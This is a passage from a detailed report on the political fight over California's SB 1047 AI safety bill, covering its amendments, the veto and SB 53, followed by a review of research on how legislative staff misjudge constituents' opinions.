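These explanations are plausible but unproven. There seem to be no published counts of how far each claim about SB 1047 spread, and people forget the false claims that never became famous. Marcus's article includes one small comparison from 3 September 2026. The post announcing that "all" AI development would stop had 309,000 views, against 111,000 for Sanders's own post about his bill, which had been up for three hours longer. But Sanders's post had more likes and about three times as many reposts. The accounts had different followings, so the comparison cannot show that the error drew the readers, and which post spread further depends on whether one counts views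 or likes and reposts.

By contrast, much of a central complaint in the campaign to delay the European Union's AI Act was easy to verify. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, published an open letter asking the EU to "stop the clock" for two years. They complained that companies faced deadlines while the rules they had to follow were still unclear. The code of practice for general-purpose models, due in May, came out a week after the letter. That November the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

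## Did the public fight over SB 1047 change the bill or cause its veto?

SB 1047's author said public criticism changed the bill's text, but the amendment that weakened the bill most came from a letter Anthropic sent to a legislative committee. There is much less evidence that the public fight caused the veto. Governor Newsom repeated none of the best-known false claims about the bill in his written reasons for the veto, and the accounts that attribute it to donors or party allies depend heavily on anonymous or partisan sources.

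Some steps in this story are documented, because a participant recorded the reason or the bill's new wording matches someone's written request. Other steps are only plausible, because the order of events fits but nobody has shown that one led to the next. A few popular claims have no real support.

### From silence to a veto

Senator Wiener tried to start a discussion before he had a bill. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast on AI law, he recalled publishing an outline in 2023, texting it to investors and technology executives, and hearing almost nothing back. He also sent drafts to people who later opposed the bill, some of whom called it reasonable. He said that things were quiet for about three months after he introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, until "a few of the big accelerationist accounts had a meltdown about it on Twitter". (Accelerationists want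 AI development to go as fast as possible.) Critics have accused Wiener of listening to only one side, so he has a motive to stress how widely he consulted.

| Date in 2024 | Public argument | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Little reaction | Wiener introduces it |
| May | Critics attack it on X | Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 5 June | Wiener has promised changes at a town hall | $100 million cost threshold added |
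| 20 June | Y Combinator's letter circulates the same month | Shutdown duty narrowed, though ambiguously |
| 1 July | Wiener publishes his reply to Y Combinator and a16z | – |
| 23 July | Anthropic writes to the Assembly Appropriations Committee | – |
| 2 August | a16z answers Wiener | – |
| 6–7 August | Li's op-ed; Rep. Zoe Lofgren's letter to Wiener; letter of support from Bengio, Hinton and two others | – |
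| 15 August | Eight House Democrats urge a veto; Bengio's op-ed | Committee passes it with amendments on perjury, "reasonable care" and the attorney general |
| 28–29 August | Coalition letter against the bill the day before | Both chambers pass the final text |
| 29 September | – | Newsom vetoes it |

### Who got which amendment

The complaint that SB 1047 would cover startups led directly to the bill's cost threshold. The complaint was sound, because the earlier text had no dollar figure. Wiener announced the threshold at a town hall where he was answering critics. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

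At the same event, Wiener promised two changes for open-source developers. The bill would specify that the shutdown duty covered only models in the developer's possession, and that developers were not liable for models that someone else had significantly fine-tuned. The second change addressed a flaw that Brookings notes in the 16 May version, which let one company alter another's model indefinitely without taking over liability for it.

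In the podcast, Wiener said he made these changes in response to feedback, particularly from the open-source community, after the outburst on Twitter. His memory isn't perfect, since he also seemed to attribute to the veto message a remark that the bill had "created its own weather system", which isn't in it. But Transformer's report from the time supports his account of the amendments, so it is reasonable to treat the link between public criticism and the June changes as documented. It is unknown how much of the feedback came through posts and how much through meetings.

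Legislators fixed the remaining ambiguity in the shutdown clause in August, soon after Li's op-ed attacked the "kill switch". She may have influenced that fix, but any influence is undocumented. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains a long list of changes but does not mention this one. Other people had also raised the problem. In *California wants to prevent an AI “catastrophe”*, one critic told GZERO Media that the clause seemed to assume that developers could control models derived from their own.

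The change to the perjury clause is the one most likely to have been made in response to a false claim. When Wiener's office announced that civil penalties would replace criminal ones, it said that opponents had misrepresented the provision. But Anthropic (2024) had also asked the committee, in a letter of 23 July, to remove "perjury" and other mentions of criminal penalties, arguing that the bill could achieve its main aims without them. Anthropic did not claim that developers could go to jail for honest mistakes. There is no way to tell how much the false claim and Anthropic's request each contributed to the change. Brookings suspects that the change made little practical difference.

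Brookings also says that misrepresentation "likely played a role" in replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", but it offers no direct evidence. Calvin says the wording changed because nobody can foresee every harm a model might cause, and because courts already use reasonable care as the usual standard in negligence cases. The change more closely matches what Anthropic requested in its letter. Anthropic objected to the state enforcing "reasonable assurance" and proposed that courts consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. The August text included such a provision. There is good evidence that Anthropic influenced the change, but it is only plausible that misrepresentation did.

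Anthropic's main request was to limit the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. The company argued that AI safety was too new for a state to prescribe methods. Its own safety policy had taken its leaders months to write, and they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted the state to make sure companies published their plans and told the truth about them. It wanted the state to act before harm occurred only against imminent catastrophic risks, and otherwise to hold companies liable after a catastrophe.

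The committee gave Anthropic most of what it asked for. Developers would face civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings calls this the most significant amendment, attributes it to Anthropic's request and judges that it greatly weakened the bill's protections. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* makes a similar complaint. As Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on 21 August, the attorney general could still ask a court for an order before any harm occurred, so Consumer Watchdog goes too far in suggesting that the attorney general could now go to court only after a disaster.

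Anthropic had also asked legislators to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator, and to set a fine-tuning threshold of at least $10 million. Legislators made both changes. The company also wanted them to extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days and to remove the identity checks on large cloud computing customers, but they did neither. Anthropic described the result as halfway between its own version and the original bill, and said the benefits now likely outweighed the costs.

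The campaign on X may have given Anthropic's seven-page letter more force. Anthropic told the committee that inessential provisions were causing much of the opposition, and it presented its amendments as a way to broaden support. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly. Wiener would have had less reason to concede so much if the bill had faced no opposition, so the public fight plausibly had an indirect effect. However, nobody has published an account of how he weighed the offer. He told Goldman in July that industry lobbyists had also suggested changes, some of which he accepted, and there is little public record of those conversations.

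The amendments won over few of the declared opponents. A coalition letter of 27 August, published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), acknowledged that supporters had made the changes "in good faith" but still objected that the bill regulated model development. Rewording a clause can satisfy critics of that clause but does little for people who think the state should regulate only what people do with AI.

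### The path of Li's op-ed

On 6 August, Fortune published Fei-Fei Li's op-ed, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024). Li attacked the shutdown duty, called the cost threshold arbitrary, complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, and offered to work with Wiener on something better. Within three days, CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, had passed her arguments on to its readers, along with a letter Lofgren sent Wiener on 7 August.

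On 15 August eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto the bill. GovTech called this an "admittedly unusual move", since members of Congress seldom intervene in state legislation. Nancy Pelosi issued her own statement soon after. Lovely reports in *With Newsom's veto, Big Tech beats democracy* that both documents cited Li prominently, and that Pelosi described her as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher".

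The citations are documented, but they don't show that Li changed anyone's mind. Lofgren wrote to Wiener only one day after the op-ed appeared. When Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) explained the basis of their position to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August, they did not mention Li. They pointed to the staff scientists and lawyers of the House Science Committee, where Lofgren was the senior Democrat, and to fifteen hearings since 2019. They argued mainly that the tests and standards the bill relied on were too immature to support such a restrictive law. They added that a dangerous open model published in another state would still reach California through the internet.

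For these two members, Li probably lent authority to a view they already held. There is no comparable record of how Pelosi or the other six formed their views. The members' letter can't have caused the August amendments, because they sent it on the day the committee adopted them.

Li's op-ed also started a dispute over disclosure. Fortune's author line described her as a computer scientist "widely credited with being the 'Godmother of AI'". Neither that line nor the op-ed mentioned that she had founded an AI startup, World Labs, or that a16z, which was campaigning against the bill, had invested in it. The Verge had already reported the investment on 17 July. Readers commenting on an open letter from Marcus to Li linked to that article, but at least one of them had not known about the investment. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Fortune (2024) reported that World Labs had raised $230 million.

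In Li's defence, she wrote mainly about universities and open-source developers, which fits her work at Stanford, and nobody has produced evidence that a16z asked her to write. But her company had $230 million and might one day have trained a model above the bill's $100 million threshold, so her interest was relevant, and Fortune could easily have disclosed it. The omission mattered more once Pelosi presented Li only as a leading academic. Still, disclosure probably would not have changed the outcome, because Lofgren and Eshoo seem to have relied on her very little.

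Supporters of the bill used the same channels. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), sent to Newsom and the leaders of both chambers on 7 August, called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. Bengio published an op-ed in Fortune (2024) eight days later. Both sides therefore had prestigious authors in a business magazine, which should roughly have cancelled out. Only the opponents had a group of senior Democrats in Congress willing to repeat their case to a Democratic governor.

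### The votes and the veto message

The legislature heard the same arguments as Newsom and passed the bill comfortably. The Assembly vote was 49–15, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* gives the final Senate vote as 30–9. (Other published tallies differ by a vote.)

Opposition in the Senate had grown since May, when only one senator voted no. Yes votes fell only from 32 to 30 in the 40-seat chamber, so the increase in noes came mostly from a fall in the number of senators who didn't vote. The summer's campaign may have persuaded some of those who hadn't voted in May to oppose the bill, even though the August text demanded less of developers than the earlier version. The opposition did not come close to defeating the bill, but supporters in the Assembly were five votes short of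 the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for the veto. First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that the law could give the public "a false sense of security". Second, the bill did not account for how people used a model. It would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He also wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading.

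In explaining his veto, Newsom did not mention programmers going to jail, proof of perfect safety, open-source developers or the shutdown duty. His explanation therefore does not support the claim that the best-known misreadings of the bill caused the veto. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that California had no role in AI risks that touch on national security. Li had also criticised the cost threshold, but she feared that it would one day cover academic models, while Newsom feared that it would miss dangerous small ones.

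Newsom's message matches Lofgren's letter more closely. According to CalChamber, her letter of 7 August supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom used the same eight words in a sentence about the federal AI Safety Institute. The phrase may have been in common use, but the match suggests that somebody in the governor's office had read her letter or something derived from it. Her call for a firmer evidence base also resembles his. After the veto, in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data". Lofgren may plausibly have influenced the message, then, but through an argument about evidence rather than one about the kill switch.

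### Rival explanations of the veto

Many supporters of the bill did not believe Newsom's reasons for vetoing it. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that he would have welcomed this input while he could still change the text. He had told Goldman much the same in July, when his staff were trying to get feedback from the administration. The strongest reason to doubt that the bill's design was Newsom's only reason for the veto is that he had several months to ask for a better-designed bill.

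The fullest account of the alternative, that Newsom vetoed the bill as a favour to political allies, comes from the blog Astral Codex Ten. Its author supported the bill and attributes most of his story to "anonymous sources in the pro-1047 community". He gives most weight to Ron Conway, a technology investor and an old ally of Newsom. In 2021, Conway helped organise technology companies against a recall vote that could have removed Newsom from office, and gave $200,000 to the campaign to keep him. The blogger writes that Conway "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047, but admits he doesn't fully understand why Conway cared. He suspects something similar was true of the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan. It is plausible that Newsom owed Conway a political debt, but the claim that he repaid it with the veto is a guess by the bill's supporters.

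Even this account gives the online fight a limited role. It describes a16z's campaign as the most confrontational part of the opposition and the source of most of the noise on Twitter, but "maybe not the one with the most political clout".

Pelosi publicly opposed the bill, but her motives are disputed. Politico reported that she might be trying to deny a victory to Wiener, a possible rival to her daughter for her seat in Congress. On KQED Pelosi replied that her position had "nothing to do with elections". Her motives would explain only why she spoke, and no public evidence shows whether Newsom listened to her. Lofgren and Eshoo wanted California to defer to Congress, but Newsom wrote in his veto message that a state-only approach "may well be warranted".

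Newsom's supposed ambitions for national office explain little about his veto, because they could have pushed him either way. A future presidential candidate might want to keep the goodwill of technology donors, but he might also hesitate to veto a bill that most Californians supported in polls (examined in a later section).

There is more evidence that Newsom sincerely doubted the bill than its supporters admit. Transformer reported that in the week of Wiener's town hall, before the cost threshold was in the text, Newsom avoided questions about SB 1047 but said that he worried about over-regulation and also took AI developers' warnings seriously. He took roughly the same position in September, and he had held it since before Li, Pelosi or the House members said anything. His second reason, that rules should depend on how a model is used, was also a common objection among people who had studied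 the bill. Astral Codex Ten answers that such a rule would be useless against a terrorist who had adapted a published model, since terrorists don't comply with regulations. This is a good argument against Newsom's view, but it doesn't show that he was insincere.

Newsom's first reason is harder to accept as stated. A year later he signed SB 53, which also focuses on large developers and puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so size alone cannot have been decisive. He more likely objected to SB 1047's liability for developers, though he did not name it in his message.

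These explanations can all be partly true. The public fight may have made the veto politically easier. With Pelosi, eight House members and a famous Stanford scientist against the bill, Newsom could reject it without appearing to side only with venture capitalists. This is plausible, but it assumes that he needed their support to veto it.

### Why SB 53 does not settle the question

SB 53 seems a natural comparison because Wiener took this second frontier AI bill to the same governor, who signed it. The main difference in substance is that SB 1047 was a liability law, which Wiener said on the podcast "didn't fly", so SB 53 is largely a transparency law. It does not specify what a company's safety policy must contain. A company could declare that it has no policy, and Wiener is counting on public embarrassment to prevent that. Developers below the revenue threshold publish only a summary.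 Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and employees can report serious dangers even if their employer has broken no law.

Wiener also wrote SB 53 in stages. He began with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Lofgren and Eshoo had said in 2024 that they would support both. Wiener said he would consider adding more after hearing from a group of experts, which Newsom had announced on the day of the veto to propose new safeguards. Li was its best-known member, and Wiener describes the group as two opponents of SB 1047 and one person more sympathetic to it. The group's report came out in the spring of 2025, and Wiener based the transparency rules on its recommendations.

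This changed the politics as well as the text. Newsom's office had not helped to shape the bill he received in 2024, but the 2025 bill, as the Office of Senator Scott Wiener emphasised, enacted the advice of experts Newsom had chosen. A veto would have meant rejecting his own advisers. Some of the people best placed to lead a campaign against the bill had also helped to write the report it was based on.

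It is harder to say how vocal the opposition to SB 53 was, because there seems to be no published count of posts, letters or op-eds for either bill. Wiener called the 2024 fight "exceptionally painful" and said he lost supporters over it. He described nothing like it for SB 53, which suggests a calmer year, but this is one participant's impression.

Even if the debate over SB 53 was much quieter, its signing would not show that quiet debate gets bills signed, because the milder text could have produced both the calm and the signature. The politics had also changed. By October 2025 Washington had turned against AI regulation, and one of the podcast's hosts thought political momentum had moved away from the safety movement over the previous six to twelve months. Congress had tried and failed to block state AI laws, which may have given a Democratic governor a new reason to defend them. Newsom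 also signed every bill Wiener sent him in 2025, which had never happened before, so the signature may partly reflect better relations between the two men. To isolate the effect of the debate, a researcher would need two bills with similar duties and similar backing from the governor, only one of which attracted a loud campaign. SB 1047 and SB 53 differ on nearly all of these points.

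## How do legislators and their staff judge what constituents think?

Legislators and their staff judge public opinion mostly by what they hear from the people who contact them and the organisations they already deal with. In 2016, political scientists compared senior congressional staff's estimates of constituents' opinions with survey data. Most of the estimates were badly wrong, usually because staff thought their constituents were more conservative than the surveys showed. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for AI. The evidence comes from issues such as gun sales and the minimum wage, and only some of it applies to AI safety bills.

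### How an office forms its picture

Beth Simone Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told a House subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year (*Written Testimony of Dr. Beth Simone Noveck*, 2025). That is about 400 a day for each of the 535 members, although the count includes tour requests and requests for help as well as views on bills. No member could read them all, so junior staff log the messages, senior staff look at the totals, and the member hears a summary.

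For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed senior staff about how they judge what constituents think, and later interviewed eighteen of them. Offices generally enter every call, email, letter and fax in a database, sort the entries by subject, and count how many people are for and against a given bill. Staff often include the count when they recommend how to vote. They also use it at weekly meetings to tell the member which issues constituents raised most. Some offices also draw on town halls, civic association meetings, constituents' comments on social media and an occasional poll. The researchers assume that staff follow the local press and keep in touch with community leaders as well.

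Most House offices can't afford to run representative surveys of their districts regularly, so members seldom know what their constituents as a whole think of a bill. When residents don't voice an opinion, which is most of the time, staff ask organisations instead. An aide preparing advice on an education bill might call the teachers' union, school administrators and the state government. An aide working on a frontier AI bill would have more trouble finding organisations to ask, because the bill covers few companies and most are based in California. An office in another state would probably ask national trade associations, or local firms that use AI but don't develop it.

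Staff disagree about how much constituent mail matters. In the 2016 survey, more than 80% of senior aides called constituent opinion or communication very or extremely important to their advice. But LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, based on a survey of staff in 26 offices, found that offices use correspondence to monitor rough sentiment and send replies, and that it rarely influences policy. The junior staff who log the messages described them as often misinformed, too late, or unrelated to anything the member was working on. Senior aides have an obvious reason to say that constituents come first, and the junior aides who handle the mail don't always see how decisions are made. Both accounts could be true of an office that counts its mail carefully and notices which subjects draw a lot of it, but only occasionally changes a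 position because of it.

Staff are particularly dismissive of the form letters that advocacy groups organise online. One chief of staff recalled answering such an email from a constituent, who had apparently forgotten signing it and replied that he had never contacted the office. In the House, these messages arrive through a separate channel, Communicating with Congress, which may have made them easier to ignore. Staff give more weight to people who call, write their own letters or turn up at a town hall, because these take effort. That favours residents who have spare time and the support of organisations.

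Staff may be changing how they filter constituent mail. They now use AI to sort it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). AI may also write some of the letters, a problem that a later section covers.

### How far off the estimates were

In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez and his colleagues emailed the chief of staff and legislative director of every House and Senate office, who turn letters, lobbying and research into advice for the member. They received 101 responses from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. Staff from Democratic offices made up 54% of the sample but only 43% of all senior staff. Otherwise the respondents resembled senior staff as a whole.

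Each aide moved a slider between 0% and 100% to estimate what share of people in the member's district or state would agree with each of five policies. The researchers compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion there. For four of the policies, they based these estimates on a national survey of about 50,000 people, statistically adjusting the results to match the kinds of people who live in each district. For the fifth, on climate, they used estimates from earlier work that used a similar method.

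| Policy | Actual support across districts | Staff errors |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks on gun sales | 73–95% | 91% of staff guessed too low |
| Limits on carbon dioxide | 50–82% | 78% guessed too low |
| $300 billion for infrastructure | 72–86% | Nearly all Republican staff guessed too low; Democratic staff erred the same way, but by less |
| $12 minimum wage | 57–90% | Same pattern as infrastructure |
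| Repeal of the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare) | 39–69% | Every Democratic aide guessed too low; nearly every Republican aide guessed too high |

Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion* reports that Republican staff overestimated constituents' support for the conservative position by 20 to 49 percentage points, depending on the policy. Democratic staff overestimated it by 5 to 11 points, except on health care, where they overestimated support for Obamacare by 24 points.

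These aides mostly could not tell a supportive district from a sceptical one. Their guesses had no reliable relationship with actual opinion in eight of the ten combinations of party and policy. The exceptions were Democratic staff on the minimum wage and on repealing the Affordable Care Act. A constant error would do limited harm, because an aide who always guessed 20 points too low could still identify which districts were more supportive.

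Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues checked whether something other than misjudgment could explain the gap between aides' guesses and the estimates of public opinion. The district estimates for climate policy could be off by about seven points, but 72% of the aides who answered that question missed by more than that. Aides' guesses did not match the views of their party's voters either, and every aide interviewed had understood the question to mean everyone in the district or state. Likely voters across the country held much the same views as other citizens, so the errors probably did not come from staff thinking only of likely voters.

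Aides who had spent longer in Congress were no more accurate at judging constituents' opinions, and those whose bosses faced close races did little better than those whose bosses held safe seats. The main exception was gun policy, where Republican aides in tighter races were more accurate. Even so, a Republican aide who expected their boss to win by only two points was off by an estimated 43 points on that issue.

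Aides' own opinions predicted their errors. On every policy, aides who supported it gave higher estimates of public support than those who opposed it, by between 17 points (infrastructure) and 36 points (guns). Psychologists call this egocentric bias, the habit of using one's own beliefs as a guide to everyone else's. Furnas and LaPira (2024) found it among unelected political elites more generally, including government officials, lobbyists and media figures. *A Comment on "The People Think What I Think"* (Baldwin, Becker and colleagues, 2024) summarises their result by saying that strong supporters of a policy overestimated public support by about ten points and strong opponents underestimated it by about ten.

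Egocentric bias alone cannot explain why Democratic staff also tended to overestimate their constituents' conservatism, because it would push liberals and conservatives in opposite directions. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) found the same skew among state politicians of both parties, and traced part of it to conservatives being more likely to contact their representatives. Because it concerns state politicians, that finding is more relevant to the AI bills passed in California and New York than findings about Congress are, but it describes who was writing to politicians a decade ago. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also warn that the surge in contact during Trump's first term, which came after their 2016 survey, may have changed some of their results.

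### Interest groups, donors and company letters

Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions, environmental organisations and other mass-membership groups made larger errors. So did aides whose bosses got a larger share of their campaign money from the industries concerned. These are correlations, and the researchers could not tell whether the errors were linked to the groups' business ties or to their politics, because nearly all the business groups they asked about were conservative and all the mass-membership groups were liberal. Aides might also seek out groups that confirm what they already believe, in which case their errors would explain their choice of groups. The survey therefore included two experiments.

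One of them dealt with donors. Few aides would admit to a stranger that campaign contributors influence their thinking, so the researchers used a list experiment, which lets people answer without revealing which items apply to them. They asked aides how many of the people or groups on a list, not which ones, had given them a new perspective on a policy before Congress in the past year. A random half of the aides saw four entries: someone from a business, someone from a union, and a legislative aide from each party. The other half saw those four plus "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member". Because the split was random, both halves should have counted about the same number of the first four entries on average, so the difference between their averages estimates the share of aides who counted the donor group.

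The averages were 2.84 for the short list and 3.30 for the long one. The difference of about 0.45 implies that roughly 45% of senior staff had changed their perspective after talking to a contributor. The estimate is very imprecise because there were so few respondents. Its standard error is 0.27, and its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 98%.

The 45% figure refers to aides who gained new perspectives from speaking with a group that had contributed money. It is usually summarized, including in the paper's introduction, as the share of aides who changed their opinion about legislation after a group gave money. But an aide might have learned just as much from the same conversation if the group had given nothing, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the money. It does suggest that aides listen to donors and find some of what they say persuasive.

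In the other experiment, aides imagined that their office had received letters about a bill under debate. The researchers randomly varied the number of letters (2, 20 or 200), whether they supported the bill, whether their wording was similar, and who had sent them. When the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62% of aides considered them very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% when they came from ordinary constituents and 29% when they came from members of a nonprofit citizens' group.

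This result is striking because a single company's workforce is seldom a cross-section of a district. Staff may defer to employees on policies that affect their firm, but that would be a reason to consider the letters well informed, not representative. Each version had only 17 to 36 respondents, the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance, and the letters were imaginary. Aides also said they would be more likely to mention employees' letters to their boss than letters from ordinary constituents, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

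The team later analysed the other variations, using aides' ratings on a four-point scale of how likely they were to mention the letters to the member. Receiving twenty letters instead of two raised the average rating by 0.92 points. Going from twenty to two hundred added 0.44, though that gain is less certain. Similar wording lowered the average by 0.49 and also led aides to give the letters less weight in their advice. But aides did not consider similarly worded letters any less representative, so they seem to discount form letters because signing one takes so little effort.

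If California's legislative staff behave like their counterparts in Washington, these results suggest that they may have discounted the form letter Andreessen Horowitz offered on its website during the campaign against SB 1047. They may have given more weight to the Y Combinator letter, which startups co-signed, because it looks more like the company mail that Washington staff took most seriously as a guide to local opinion. Nobody has published a study of how legislators interpreted either letter.

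### Why an honest count can mislead

An office can log every letter correctly and still misjudge which side most constituents are on. In a hypothetical district, 1,000 residents have a view on a bill, with 600 in favour and 400 against. If 5% of opponents write to their representative but only 1% of supporters do, the office receives 20 letters against the bill and 6 in favour. About 23% of the letters support the bill, although 60% of the residents with a view do.

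The result does not depend on the size of the district or the exact response rates. If a share *s* of those with a view support a bill, and opponents are *r* times as likely to write, then support in the mail is

*s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

With the invented figures, this is 0.6 / (0.6 + 2.0), again about 23%. Even if opponents were only one and a half times as likely to write as supporters, the mail would be evenly split.

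More mail does not solve the problem. If ten times as many people on both sides had written, the office would have counted 60 letters in favour and 200 against. The percentage would be the same, but staff would probably trust it more. They could correct the figure if they knew how much more likely opponents were to write, but they can't learn that from the letters, because a district where only 23% of people supported the bill and both sides were equally likely to write would produce the same split.

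The bias can also favour a bill. The campaign site 5 Calls has two pages that ask visitors to call Congress about AI. One is *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*, and the other supports the AI Kill Switch Act. If most of the calls an office receives about that bill come from the site's users, the office's log will show nearly unanimous support.

A legislator may have good reason to listen more closely to constituents who write. These constituents might care more about the bill or have more to lose from it, and majorities have sometimes been slow to recognise a just cause. But an office that reasons this way is measuring how strongly people feel, and it makes a mistake if it treats the same count of messages as an estimate of how many people agree.

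### Offering officials better information

If legislators misjudge public opinion because they lack good polls, giving them good polls should help. Kalla and Porter (2020) tested this in two field experiments, reported in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*. They built an online dashboard of constituent opinion from a large 2016 national survey and invited sitting legislators to look up their own districts. The first experiment covered 2,346 state legislators.

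Despite extensive efforts to reach legislators, only 11% opened the dashboard in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. In the first experiment, Democrats and legislators from wealthier districts were the most likely to open it. Legislators who opened it were no better than the others at estimating what their constituents thought.

Kalla and Porter suggest that elected officials may resist factual information. Most legislators may instead have ignored the dashboard because they receive a great many unsolicited emails, or because it covered several issues and had little to do with that week's votes. Because so few looked, the experiments could also have missed a modest gain in accuracy among those who did. The low interest is still hard to reconcile with one congressional chief of staff's statement to interviewers that his office would like representative surveys of its constituents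 but could not afford them.

In an earlier field experiment by Butler and Nickerson (2011), however, legislators who received information about their constituents' opinions seemed to vote more in line with those opinions. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because one concerns votes and the other concerns estimates, but together they make it hard to say that data never matters. Accurate information may still not change a legislator's own position. The Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* discusses research by Furnas and by Adam Thal, who found that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents are struggling financially. It concludes that correcting such errors does not change elites' opinions.

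### What carries over to AI bills

No published study appears to have asked legislators or their staff to estimate what constituents think about AI. Existing surveys ask officials for their own views. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022 and received responses from 129, about 2% of those they contacted. Asked to choose between two statements, 73% chose the one that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over the one that its benefits were tremendous and its risks fairly easy to address. These answers predate ChatGPT and every frontier AI bill, so they are a poor guide to what legislators think now.

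Officials may misjudge constituents through egocentric bias, the tendency to assume that others share one's views, but it is unclear in which direction they would err. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a multi-country survey, found that elite respondents were less likely than others to put safety before innovation. If legislators share that leaning and project it onto voters, they will underestimate support for safety rules. They might err differently on preemption. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of congressional aides want a mix of federal and state AI regulation. Those aides may assume that their constituents agree, whether or not the constituents have thought about the issue.

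The five policies in the 2016 survey were all prominent, and Congress had voted on most of them within about a year. AI safety bills are more obscure. Staff who misjudged opinion on gun sales would presumably find an obscure bill harder still, but it's less clear what counts as misjudging opinion when most residents have never heard of the bill. Pollsters can describe the bill and ask for a reaction, but the result might change with the description. Many legislators may be shaping opinion on AI bills as much as discovering it. One speaker at a House hearing, quoted in the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Subcommittee Hearing on Future of Constituent Engagement* (2025), said that the average constituent often hasn't made up her mind and wants to hear from her representative first.

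Obscurity also makes each message count for more. An office that receives thousands of letters about health care may receive a handful about incident reporting by AI developers, and the letters experiment found its clearest gain between two letters and twenty. Twenty residents who each wrote their own letter about an AI bill might therefore get it mentioned to the member. That is an extrapolation from imaginary letters about an unnamed bill, and being mentioned is a long way from changing a vote. (Whether legislators also respond to attention on X is the subject of the next section.)

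The findings about business influence apply less well to AI. On guns, carbon and the minimum wage, business groups mostly opposed the policy and leaned the same way politically, but AI companies were divided over SB 1047. An office that hears mainly from companies may still get a skewed picture of opinion, but the direction of the skew will depend on which companies call, and perhaps on the legislator's party. When Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, and the general public somewhat higher. Democrats ranked academics and the federal government higher. Both parties were equally willing to hear from academics on specific ethical or security questions.

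Legislators need outsiders even more to explain what an AI bill would do. Noveck points out that congressional committees have about 40% fewer staff than in 1980 and that Congress's own research and auditing agencies have shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. McDaniel's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reports that Senate offices can use ordinary chatbots but not the more advanced tools they are debating how to regulate. Many of the local officials surveyed for *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* also said they felt underprepared for decisions about AI, and Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes similar confusion among forty state legislators who answered an anonymous poll.

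A trusted expert may matter more on AI than on the minimum wage, where an aide already has some idea of what the policy means. Lofgren and Eshoo, who opposed SB 1047, could cite the scientists and lawyers of the House Science Committee, but most members have no such staff. An aide who can't judge whether a shutdown requirement covers downloaded copies of a model has to rely on someone else's judgement, and might also rely on that person's account of what constituents want.

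Official efforts to ask the public directly have not shown legislators what constituents as a whole think. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) summarises research on government consultations about AI in the United States, Australia and Colombia. Fewer than 1% of citizens took part, and officials rarely showed whether the responses had affected their decisions. The low turnout would matter less if the participants were a random sample, but they volunteer, as letter writers do. So do the people who answer the *Technology, AI, Privacy & Online Safety Survey*, an online questionnaire that California Assemblymember Schiavo's office posted for residents. She can learn from it what worries the people who answer, but not how common those worries are in her district.

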